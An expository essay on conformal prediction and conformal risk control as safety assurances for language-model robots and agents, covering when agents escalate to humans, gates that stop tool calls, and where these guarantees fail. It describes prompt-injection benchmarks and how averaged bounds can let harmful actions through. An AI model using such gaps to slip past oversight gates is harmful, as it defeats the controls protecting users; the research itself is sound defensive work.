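# Limits of statistical coverage as a safety assurance for capable agents

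## How an agent is calibrated to ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of answers, rather than a single one, that contains the correct answer with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. It uses labelled past cases to determine how large the set must be. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s on. Since 2023, roboticists have applied it to robots that get their plans from a large language model. The size of the set determines whether the robot acts on its own or asks a person for help.

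Such a robot comes with a proven numerical guarantee, which is attractive to anyone who has to argue that the robot is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A conformal guarantee can be part of that evidence, and how strongly it supports the case depends on what it bounds and on the assumptions the bound requires.

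Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person could mean either, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". The language model in the example assigns a probability of 0.44 to microwaving the plastic bowl and 0.41 to microwaving the metal one. Putting a bowl in the recycling bin gets 0.08, and putting one in the landfill bin gets 0.03. A robot that always took the most likely option would have picked the safe bowl, but only by a margin of 0.03. KnowNo instead keeps every option with a probability above a cut-off, here 0.21. Both microwave options are above it, so the robot asks which bowl the person wants.

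### Where the cut-off comes from

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, sets the cut-off from data. An engineer who chose a cut-off of 0.21 by feel would have no idea how often the correct plan falls below it. The "split" is between the model's training data and the calibration set, a batch of labelled tasks the model has never seen.

The calibration procedure described in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts by scoring each calibration task. The score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. In one KnowNo example, an apple and a dirty sponge are on the counter, and the user says "It is rotten" and asks the robot to dispose of it. The model gives a probability of 0.56 to composting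 the apple, which is the correct option, so the task's score is 0.44.

Next the engineer chooses an error level ε, the share of failures the user accepts. With n calibration tasks, the engineer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold q̂, a quantile with roughly a fraction 1 − ε of the scores at or below it.

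When a new task arrives, nobody has labelled the correct option yet, but the model's probabilities for all the options are there to read. The prediction set consists of every option whose own score, one minus its probability, is no higher than q̂. In other words, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂, and the cut-off of 0.21 in the bowl example corresponds to a threshold of 0.79. The coverage inequality then holds:

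P(the prediction set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − ε

If no scores are tied, this probability is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1), so with a few hundred tasks the coverage barely exceeds its target.

### A case with 19 tasks

For example, with 19 calibration tasks and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, or the second largest, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the model gave the correct option probabilities of 0.21 and 0.12 on its two worst tasks, the scores for those tasks are 0.79 and 0.88. The threshold is therefore 0.79, and the robot keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.21. In the calibration set, 18 of the 19 correct options meet that cut-off.

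Suppose a twentieth task is drawn in the same way as the first 19. If the score of its correct option is added to the list and all 20 scores are sorted, it is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions. The prediction set contains the correct option when that score is among the lowest 18, which has probability 18/20, or exactly 0.9 if there are no ties. This is the core of the proof, and it doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is. The n + 1 in the formula counts the new task along with the old ones. With only eight calibration tasks and ε = 0.1, the formula gives the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the convention is to keep every option.

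The calibration tasks and the new task must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) notes that draws without replacement from a finite pool do too. The condition generally fails when, for example, nineteen calibration tasks come from a kitchen and the new task comes from a workshop.

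The 0.9 is an average over both the tasks the robot may meet and the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. This kind of coverage is called marginal coverage. It does not guarantee 0.9 coverage for tasks with bowls, or for any other single kind of task. Coverage that holds for each particular input is called conditional coverage, and no method can guarantee it in full generality.

The guarantee holds even when the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the prediction set would be a random selection of options, large enough to contain the correct one as often as required. A robot using such sets would ask for help with nearly everything. Some researchers therefore work on improving the planner. *CoFineLLM* (2025) presents a way to fine-tune language models for robot planning that takes the later conformal step into account. In its experiments,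 this method produced smaller prediction sets and fewer requests for help than the baselines.

### From free text to five options

Conformal prediction needs a list of options with a probability for each, and a language model that writes plans in free text doesn't produce one. The probability of a whole sentence is a poor substitute. It is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer sentences get lower probabilities regardless of merit. The model also spreads its probability over many phrasings of the same plan, such as "open the drawer and put the sponge in" and "put the sponge in the drawer after opening it", though the difference in wording doesn't matter to the user.

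Ren and colleagues avoid both problems by using a multiple-choice question. The first prompt contains a description of the scene, the user's instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes, and the model replies with four possible next steps that differ in meaning. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. A second prompt asks for the letter of the correct option. Each letter is a single token, and the probability the model assigns to it serves as the probability of that option. The added option matters for the statistics as well as for the user because it gives every task a correct label even when the model's four suggestions are all wrong.

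The prediction set determines whether the robot acts or asks for help. If the set holds exactly one plan, a lower-level controller carries it out. With the cut-off at 0.21, the robot would compost the rotten apple without asking, but only just, because the model assigns 0.20 to throwing the sponge in the landfill bin. If the set holds several options or none, the robot asks a person, who picks the correct option from those offered or halts the robot if the correct option is not among them. When the correct answer is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing action.

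Under this arrangement, the task can fail only when the set misses the correct option, which happens with probability at most ε. If the set contains only the correct option, the robot does the right thing unaided. If it also contains other options, the person points to the correct one. The bound covers two different kinds of failure together, since the robot may carry out a wrong plan on its own, or the person may see only wrong plans and stop it.

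### One calibration set for many tasks

Marginal coverage averages over calibration sets, but an engineer draws one set and keeps it. Strictly, the guarantee requires a fresh calibration set for every new task. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws without ties, long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, the distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

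With 19 tasks, long-run coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is the target of 0.9, but the spread is wide. About 42% of such calibration sets would leave the robot with long-run coverage below 0.9, and about 8% would leave it below 0.8. An engineer couldn't tell from the 19 tasks alone whether this had happened. Larger sets reduce the spread. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 tasks as a rule of thumb, which typically keeps coverage between 0.88 and 0.92.

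Ren and colleagues calibrate on 400 tasks and handle the remaining spread by using a stricter error level, ε̂, than the one they promise. They accept a δ = 0.01 chance of drawing a misleading calibration set, so they lower ε̂ until the Beta distribution puts at most δ of its probability below the promised coverage.

Suppose an engineer wants to promise at most 15% failures (ε = 0.15) with 99% confidence in the calibration set. Calibrating at 0.15 itself would make the threshold the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, and a little under half of all calibration sets would then fall short of 85% coverage. The chance of a shortfall is slightly more than 1% at the 356th smallest score and drops below 1% at the 357th, which corresponds to an ε̂ of about 0.11. The engineer therefore has to calibrate as if for 11% failures. A higher threshold means a lower cut-off, so the robot produces larger sets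 and asks more questions. The method needs little labelling time, with 400 examples taking about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step tasks.

This stronger guarantee requires the tasks to be independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability is not enough, because the quantiles of the calibration scores must settle near their true values as the sample grows, and with exchangeable data they may not.

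Ren and colleagues' first proposition applies to tasks in which the model plans once. If the robot seeks help whenever the prediction set does not contain exactly one option, then with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, it completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks from the same distribution. The proposition also covers the amount of help. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, no other scheme with the same completion rate has smaller prediction sets on average.

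The claim about help is much weaker than the completion guarantee. It needs accurate probabilities, which the guarantee does not, and Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, find that a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) is significantly overconfident when asked directly to choose among a robot's options. Smaller sets also don't necessarily mean fewer questions, because the robot interrupts the user for a set of two options just as it does for a set of five. Ren and colleagues leave for future work a method that minimises the number of interruptions.

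### Tasks with several steps

Sorting three items onto two plates takes several decisions, and the argument so far does not apply to each one separately. What the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first, so the steps are not independent draws. Errors would also accumulate. If each of ten steps had a coverage of 0.9 and the misses were independent, all ten sets would contain the correct option only about 35% of the time.

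KnowNo handles tasks with several steps by treating the whole sequence of steps as one data point. For each calibration task, a person labels the correct option at every step, and the probability for the sequence is the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step. For example, if the model gives the correct options in a three-step task probabilities of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.90, the sequence's probability is 0.35 and its score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The engineer then computes the threshold from the sequence scores as before.

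In use, the robot reaches the steps one at a time, so it cannot know the lowest probability in advance. It can still apply the same cut-off at each step, because the lowest of several probabilities clears a cut-off if and only if all of them do. The sets it forms at the individual steps therefore each contain the correct option exactly when the set for the whole sequence would have contained the correct sequence.

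The calibration sequences come from runs in which every earlier action was correct, so they may not resemble the situations a robot faces after a mistake. The proof deals with this gap by considering each step in turn. As long as the set contains the correct option, the robot takes the correct action, with or without help, and stays on the kind of path that the calibration covered. The first time the set misses the correct option, the task counts as failed, and ε already allows for that failure.

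The second proposition extends the first to whole tasks. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of new multi-step tasks, provided it asks for help at every step where the prediction set does not contain exactly one option. The same condition about true probabilities applies to the size of the prediction sets. Because each task is scored by its worst step, a longer task has more chances of receiving a low score. The cut-off therefore tends to fall as tasks grow longer, and the robot asks for help more often at every step, including the easy ones.

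Yuan and colleagues still calibrate whole sequences by their worst step. They use 80 sequences of two or three decisions each, with a target coverage of 0.85. They state their theorem in the marginal form, without the correction for a single calibration set. By the same Beta calculation, long-run coverage from 80 sequences has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so a true coverage of 0.81 would not be unusual.

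### What has to be true

Both propositions concern new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. A task consists of an environment, an instruction and a goal that the instruction may reveal only in part. The method does not require knowing the distribution, only being able to sample from it. Ren and colleagues wrote the distributions for their experiments themselves, for instance by drawing at random from templates about coloured blocks and bowls. For a robot in a home, they imagine collecting calibration tasks from the user, who would state the true intention behind each order. One cannot tell from the calibration set whether next month's orders will resemble this month's.

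Each calibration task also needs a correct label, and the basic version assumes that exactly one option is correct. Often several are acceptable, as when someone asks for a soda and the table holds a Coke and a Sprite. Ren and colleagues then treat the acceptable option with the highest probability as the label, and the guarantee covers that option. In tasks with several steps, the person must therefore choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, even if they prefer another. Yuan and colleagues instead score by the acceptable option with the lowest probability. They aim for sets that include everything the user might have meant, but this makes the agent ask more questions.

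Coverage translates into completed tasks only if the person who answers the robot wants the task done, tells the truth about the goal and picks the correct option whenever it is offered. KnowNo does not allow for human error. If the robot asked for help on 60% of tasks and the person answered 5% of those requests wrongly, human error could add up to three percentage points of failure on top of ε without changing the coverage figure.

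The model receives only a text description of the scene, and the guarantee assumes that this description includes every object that matters. If the object detector misses the plastic bowl, the description mentions only the metal one, and the robot may well put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

Finally, the robot must be able to carry out whatever plan it chooses. If it chooses correctly but then drops a bowl, the prediction set still counts as a success even though the robot has failed the user. Yuan and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and relax it by changing the options. Their system draws ten possible movements from the robot's control policy, predicts with a learned simulator where each would lead, and has a vision-language model describe the predicted outcomes in words. The options are those descriptions, with duplicates merged, and "none of the above". If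 only "none of the above" clears the cut-off, the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movements, and the corrections become training data. The theorem behind this system also requires the descriptions to faithfully represent the movements' outcomes.

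## The case that coverage is a real assurance

Supporters of conformal calibration accept these assumptions and argue that the alternatives offer less assurance. Earlier language-model planners either never asked for clarification or relied on prompts tuned to keep the robot from asking too often. Ren and colleagues point out that neither approach ensures that asking for help achieves a chosen success rate. A conformal threshold lets the user set that rate before deployment.

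The coverage inequality holds exactly for small samples, while many statistical results become accurate only as the data grow without limit. An engineer can also apply it to a commercial system without knowing how that system works. A weak model causes more interruptions, which are easy to notice, but the failure rate stays within the bound.

### KnowNo's results in 2023

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo mainly with PaLM-2L, a Google language model of the time. In simulation, an arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following instructions that were ambiguous in one of three ways. Some used an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Others left the number of blocks vague, or left out which side of a bowl the person wanted a block on. The target success rate was 0.85, and each method ran 200 trials in each of the three settings. KnowNo came closest to the target overall.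 (With 200 trials, chance alone typically moves an observed rate by two or three percentage points.)

The most useful comparison is with Simple Set, which uses the same probabilities as KnowNo but treats them as accurate. It adds options to the set, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities sum to more than the target success level. Simple Set did not consistently reach the target, and the baselines deviated further from it as the instructions became more ambiguous. At some success levels, KnowNo needed up to 24% less human help than Simple Set. Two other baselines prompted the model directly, one to state whether it was certain and the other to list the plausible options, but neither lets the user choose the error rate.

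Three experiments used real robots. In the first, an arm sorted three toy food items according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The prompt revealed only some of these preferences. The experiment included 50 trials of each method, KnowNo and Simple Set. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them in drawers or disposed of them. Some of its instructions had an unsafe interpretation, like the one about the metal bowl. In the third, a two-armed robot received ambiguous instructions in all ten trials, asked for help in nine and succeeded in nine. This experiment had only those ten trials and no comparison with Simple Set.

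| Experiment | Method | Success rate requested | Correct plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.58 of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 of steps |
| Sorting food | No help | none | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 of tasks |
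| Kitchen | No help | none | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0 |

Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set in simulation until it planned as well as KnowNo, so that they could fairly compare how much help each method needed. In the sorting task, they had to request a success rate of 58% to get 76%. When they requested 75%, the robot asked for help at 87% of steps. The success rate an engineer requests from an uncalibrated method may therefore have little to do with the result. Supporters of calibration see avoiding this mismatch as its main practical advantage.

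The hardware results are weaker evidence for the bound than the close match suggests. Getting 38 correct plans in 50 trials is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 63% and 86%, so the guarantee rests on the proof and the simulations. KnowNo also needed considerable help, asking at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, it planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, so it doesn't cover failures in execution.

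GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, provided the most direct test of the black-box claim. In multiple-choice questions, it strongly favoured the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of the options' content. Ren and colleagues ran it on the kitchen tasks without a physical robot. Calibration compensated for the bias without anyone having to diagnose it first. The model still produced the correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but the help rate rose from 0.67 to 0.86. A version of PaLM-2L trained to follow instructions also met the target with smaller sets, averaging 1.86 options instead of 2.22, but it asked for help as often as the original.

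### Do stronger models still need it?

Models have improved greatly since 2023, and a sufficiently capable model might know when to ask. Tests of factual knowledge suggest that this ability varies widely even among the strongest models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that evaluates AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises a model for guessing instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly.

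In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm measured 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. All three models were tested at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% in October. A buyer evidently can't infer from a model's general ability how readily it will abstain when it can't answer correctly.

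These figures concern factual recall, and an agent that guesses about facts may still ask sensible questions about a task. But research on agents also finds their self-assessment unreliable. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence late in the run.

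An outside calibration layer is therefore useful because it checks a model's scores against labelled outcomes, though it can't make uninformative scores informative. Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence at each step does not imply accurate confidence about the whole task, because errors at different steps are correlated. This supports KnowNo's choice to calibrate whole sequences.

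### From robots to language agents

KnowNo needs the probability of each answer letter, which many commercial models don't provide. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, instead puts the same question to a system ten times, groups answers that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by frequency. For each calibration question, the score is the rank of the first acceptable answer. The usual conformal quantile of these ranks then determines how many of the top answers to keep for a new question.

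The same data also yield a reliability level, which is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on grade-school mathematics, with acceptable answers to 474 of 500 calibration questions. Across five models and five benchmarks, the levels ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%. Someone who needs 90% reliability on a task can see which systems qualify. The level overstates the true rate nearly half the time, so Mouzouni also gives a 95% lower confidence bound, which is 92.9% for GPT-4.1 on mathematics.

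Sometimes none of the ten answers is acceptable, so no set drawn from them can contain an acceptable one. GPT-4.1 failed to produce working code in 20 attempts on 26.8% of the test problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Mouzouni therefore adds a warning, "none of the sampled candidates", after the last answer in the ranking. With probability at least 1 − α, the set contains an acceptable answer or, if the system never sampled one, the warning. Even a system that is always wrong satisfies this guarantee, because its sets include the warning often enough.

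In the main tests, with α = 0.1, at most 7.6% of questions had sets with neither an acceptable answer nor a warning. But the warning was not very informative. On three of the five benchmarks, the calibrated set for GPT-4.1 had room for two entries, so whenever all ten answers agreed, the warning filled the second. It appeared on 72% to 90% of questions, including many that the model had answered correctly.

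A common alternative is to have a language model grade the answers. Mouzouni found that GPT-4.1, used as a judge, approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers, depending on the system and benchmark. It accepted 91.5% of its own programs on HumanEval, although only 64.6% passed the tests. Calling the judge more often does not remove this bias. Conformal calibration avoids it as long as the labels come from an answer key or running the code.

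Agreement among several models can mislead in the same way. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate ten-option exam questions over four rounds. In every round, each model gave a probability for every option, and the system averaged the three distributions and applied a conformal threshold. The system acts if one option remains, passes the question and a shortlist to a person if several do, and requests a full review if none does.

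The models unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 test questions, and a system that acts on consensus would have made all of these errors. A rule that sends a question to a person whenever the final-round conformal set (α = 0.05) contains more than one option would have flagged 480 of them, or 81.9%. It would also have flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 questions where the models agreed on the right answer, so a person would have had to review more than two correct answers for every wrong one caught. The results varied greatly by subject. In law, the rule flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements but also 95.9% of the correct ones. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong ones.

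Conformal prediction adds a coverage guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer, which a plain threshold rule lacks. Wang and colleagues do not claim that it is unusually good at catching errors. A plain rule that escalates whenever the top probability is below 0.95 flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and only 26.8% of the correct ones. The coverage guarantee assumes an unchanged debate pipeline, so it does not protect against peer pressure that shifts the models' scores after calibration.

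The 81.9% figure describes the sets after the fourth round, so it is also not the share of errors that the system would prevent in use. A system that acts as soon as a single option remains might already have committed to a wrong answer in the second round. The coverage guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, but not to a stopping time that depends on the results, because each round gives a wrong answer another chance to be the only option left.

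Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, address this problem for agents that search for information over several turns. Their method, MiCP, divides the permitted error among the turns. After each search, the agent samples 15 answers and stops if they agree closely enough to pass that turn's threshold. Allowing more of the error in early turns lets the agent finish easy questions sooner but leaves less for hard ones. If the agent uses all its turns, it may add "Can't Answer" to the final set of answers.

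The tests of MiCP covered five question-answering benchmarks and three models, with 300 calibration questions, 300 test questions and at most three turns. One set of tests used ReAct, a common design in which an agent alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. Coverage met or exceeded the target in nearly every case, counting a set as correct if it included "Can't Answer" when no sampled answer was right. On one benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B needed an average of 1.8 turns instead of 3. But the sets can be too large to help most users. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the same model's sets averaged 43 candidate answers.

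### Limits the proponents acknowledge

Mouzouni stresses that coverage is an average over questions, as do Wang and colleagues. It does not bound the error rate among the cases where the system acts alone, which no person checks. Suppose a system acts alone on 6% of questions, about as often as the debate system did in law. A 5% limit on misses across all questions would allow five-sixths of those unsupervised answers to be wrong. In the law experiment, 90% of the answers that the system settled before the final round were right, which is reassuring, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

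The labels are another weak point. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 judge which answers were acceptable, without reference answers. GPT-4.1's reliability level of 96.8% on that benchmark, the highest in the study, therefore depends on the model's grading of its own answers.

A certificate also stops being valid if a company updates its model after calibration. The old and new scores are no longer exchangeable, so someone has to calibrate again. Public benchmarks may have been part of a model's training data, so Mouzouni advises organisations to calibrate on questions from their own field. Mouzouni's experiments covered single questions and answers, leaving agents that work over many turns to future research. For robots, Ren and colleagues hope to include errors of perception, movement and human judgement in the calibration.

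Mouzouni advises practitioners in medicine, law and finance to consider the reliability level alongside human oversight and field-specific tests, "never as sole evidence of safety".

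## The case for bounding harm instead of correctness

A coverage guarantee bounds how often an agent misses, regardless of how much harm each miss causes. A guarantee that allows a kitchen robot to miss the correct plan on 5% of tasks holds whether every miss puts a bowl in the wrong recycling bin or a metal bowl in the microwave. Some researchers therefore use the same calibration method to bound harm. They define a loss that measures harm and set the agent's threshold so that the expected loss stays below a chosen level.

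### Conformal risk control

The method for this is conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to losses other than a missed answer. It needs a loss between 0 and 1 for every episode, which is one complete run of the agent on a task. The simplest loss is 1 if the agent did harm and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the probability of a harmful episode. The method also needs a threshold λ that controls how much the agent may do on its own, with higher values allowing more.

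The engineer works out what each of n recorded episodes would have cost at each candidate threshold, and then picks the largest λ that satisfies

(1 + total calibration loss at λ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The 1 in the numerator counts the new episode as harmful, because its loss is not yet known. With 492 calibration episodes and α = 0.05, the numerator can be at most 0.05 × 493 = 24.65, so at most 23 calibration episodes can be harmful. With 23, the left-hand side is 24/493, or 4.87%, and with 24 it would be 5.07%. The engineer therefore chooses the most permissive threshold that stays within this limit.

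If the episodes are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new episode is then at most α. Like marginal coverage, this bound holds on average over both new episodes and calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ordinary split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The guarantee also requires that an episode's loss never falls as λ rises. To see why, suppose we knew the new episode's loss in advance, and let λ* be the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 episodes is at most α. Because λ* depends on all n + 1 episodes in the same way, the new episode's expected loss at λ* is at most α. The engineer's rule assigns the new episode the worst possible loss, so the threshold it picks is never above λ*. The proof then needs the loss condition to conclude that the new episode's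 expected loss is also at most α at the engineer's threshold, because otherwise lowering the threshold could increase harm.

Some natural safety measures can get worse as the confidence requirement gets stricter. Suppose an agent acts alone on ten cases and gets one wrong, an error rate of 10%. A stricter requirement might remove five of the correct cases and keep the wrong one, which raises the error rate to 20%. Ordinary coverage does not bound this error rate among unsupervised cases, so it is important to control it another way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) reports that standard conformal risk control can fail arbitrarily badly on non-monotonic losses like this one.

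Angelopoulos repairs the guarantee by adding a term for instability, which measures how much the result depends on any single calibration case. For the error rate among accepted cases, the bound becomes α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1), where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is left out. With 492 cases, α = 0.05 and an average K of 5, the extra term is about 1.9 percentage points. K tends to be small when the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, but the bound can be much looser when the ranking is poor.

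### Charging the agent for the whole episode

Choosing a loss is hard for an agent that takes many actions, because actions that seem acceptable separately can cause harm together. Suppose an agent opens a confidential certificate, pastes a line of it into a memo and, several steps later, sends the memo to an outside address. A reviewer who judged each action separately might approve all three. In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) propose a method called CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget) that counts all the harm the agent does before something stops it.

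CARB puts a gate between the agent and its tools. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, such as sending an email or transferring money, a small program gives the proposal a risk score between 0 and 1. The call goes ahead if the score is at most a threshold λ. At the first score above λ, the gate stops the agent before it acts and hands control to a person or an isolated test environment. A ledger records whether any of a fixed list of harmful events occurred in the actions carried out. The episode's loss is 1 if any did.

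An event stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage. The mathematics depends on this rule. Raising the threshold λ lets the agent run for longer, which can add events to the ledger but never remove them. If repairs reduced the loss, lowering λ might stop the agent after the damage but before the repair, and so increase the loss.

Calibration doesn't require new runs of the agent. Yu and colleagues take logs of episodes that ran without a gate, find where a gate at each threshold would have stopped each episode, and read the loss from the ledger up to that point. They tested CARB on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while the emails and documents it reads may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The ledger covered five kinds of harm: leaks of private data, and financial, irreversible, social and security events. They used 984 episodes from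 each of two open models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They randomly split each model's episodes into 492 for calibration and 492 for testing, and repeated the split 200 times.

For comparison, a second gate was calibrated on the rate of harmful steps. This rate is 1 divided by the number of executed actions if the episode contained harm, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Limit on harmful-step rate | Measured harmful-step rate | Harmful episodes with this gate | Harmful episodes with no gate |
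|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The step-based gate met its limit every time, but in three of the four cases it prevented no measurable harm. This is mostly because a single harmful step can be a small share of an episode's steps. If an agent takes 20 actions and leaks data with the last one, only 5% of its steps are harmful, so a 5% limit could hold even if every episode ended in a leak. The step-based gate was also at a disadvantage because its scorer received only the current action, while CARB's received earlier ones too. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the loss.

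*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone's interface, and aims to limit the share of executed actions that are harmful. Yu and colleagues name it as an example of action-level control, though their step-based gate is their own design.

The gates calibrated on whole episodes kept average harm within budget but stopped a lot of useful work. Without a gate, Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks. One version of CARB with a 5% budget cut harmful episodes to 3.5%, but it interrupted about half of all episodes, and the agent completed only 16.8% of tasks on its own. With Qwen3, the same version interrupted 99% of episodes and left almost no tasks completed. A 20% budget let Qwen2.5 run unchecked because its 13.3% harm rate was already within the limit.

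How much harmless work the gate lets through depends on whether the scorer can distinguish harmful episodes from harmless ones. Suppose a quarter of outgoing emails leak private data, and the leaks have the same distribution of scores as the harmless emails. To keep the leaks it lets through to at most 10% of all emails, blocked ones included, the gate must block at least 60% of the leaks, which means also blocking at least 60% of the harmless emails.

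G-CARB, the graph-based version of the method, gives the scorer only the records connected to the proposed action. It finds them by linking earlier records to later actions through shared identifiers or copied text. The ledger still covers everything. On AgentDojo, this filtering roughly halved the number of records the scorer received at budgets of 5% and 10%, and the agents generally completed more tasks than when the scorer received the full history. But a random selection of the same size worked about as well. The scorer adds points for any private record it receives, related or not, so removing records of any kind prevents some unnecessary stops.

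The links did matter in a test that Yu and colleagues designed to check this, with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless episodes. Every gate stopped all the leaks. The gate with the full history also stopped a third of the harmless episodes, the gate with random records stopped two-thirds, and G-CARB stopped none.

### Guarantees for a chain of steps

Other work on agents also supports calibrating the whole run. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, considers systems in which each stage has its own guarantee. For example, one stage might classify network traffic and another might identify the type of attack. If each of K stages misses the right answer with probability at most α, the chance of at least one miss can be as high as K × α. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the total allowed miss probability among the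 stages. With a 10% total, three stages get about 3.3% each, so their prediction sets grow and analysts receive more alerts.

Li tested two-stage systems with six open language models and two sets of network data. With the error budget divided between the stages by a Bonferroni correction, both stages covered the right answer in 92.7% of cases on average, against a target of 90%. The Bonferroni bound is looser than necessary when both stages tend to fail on the same hard inputs, because the chance of at least one failure is the sum of the two failure rates minus the rate at which they fail together. With a large enough audit of joint failures, Li obtained a bound 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni's. The gain shrank to 0.6% when the certificate relied only on each stage's own guarantee and a bound on the overlap. An organisation that buys its stages from different vendors would usually have only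 this more limited information.

A run can also fail without the final answer showing it. An agent might retrieve the wrong document, get an incorrect figure from a tool, and still write a plausible reply. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove that a bound on visible errors in the final answer does not cover accepted runs that failed only at an earlier step. Their method combines the steps' risk scores into one score for the run, which is one minus the product of (1 − score) over all steps. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give about 0.50, so several moderate risks can be enough for the system to intervene. As in KnowNo and CARB, only complete runs have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run may depend on one another.

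### Rare fields inside a tool call

Averaging can also hide harm within a single action. For example, an outsider's email may legitimately influence the message in a payment call, but it should never determine the account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the fields of a tool call by role. A "target" field says where the action goes, "credential" and "command" fields carry authority or instructions, and "content" fields hold ordinary text. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the control system lets the changed value through.

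Suppose a guarantee limits violations to a share α of all fields. Write p for the share of fields that are targets and V for the violation rate among targets. Violations of target fields then make up p × V of all fields. Since this cannot exceed the total, p × V ≤ α, and therefore

V ≤ α / p

The bound is tight because every violation might be in a target field. In the experiments, targets made up about 12% of fields, or 120 out of every 1,000. A 1% limit allows ten violations per 1,000 fields, and if all ten are in target fields, the violation rate among targets is about 8%. A controller that measures only the overall rate would have to keep that rate at or below 0.12% to guarantee 1% for targets, and would block many harmless fields as a result.

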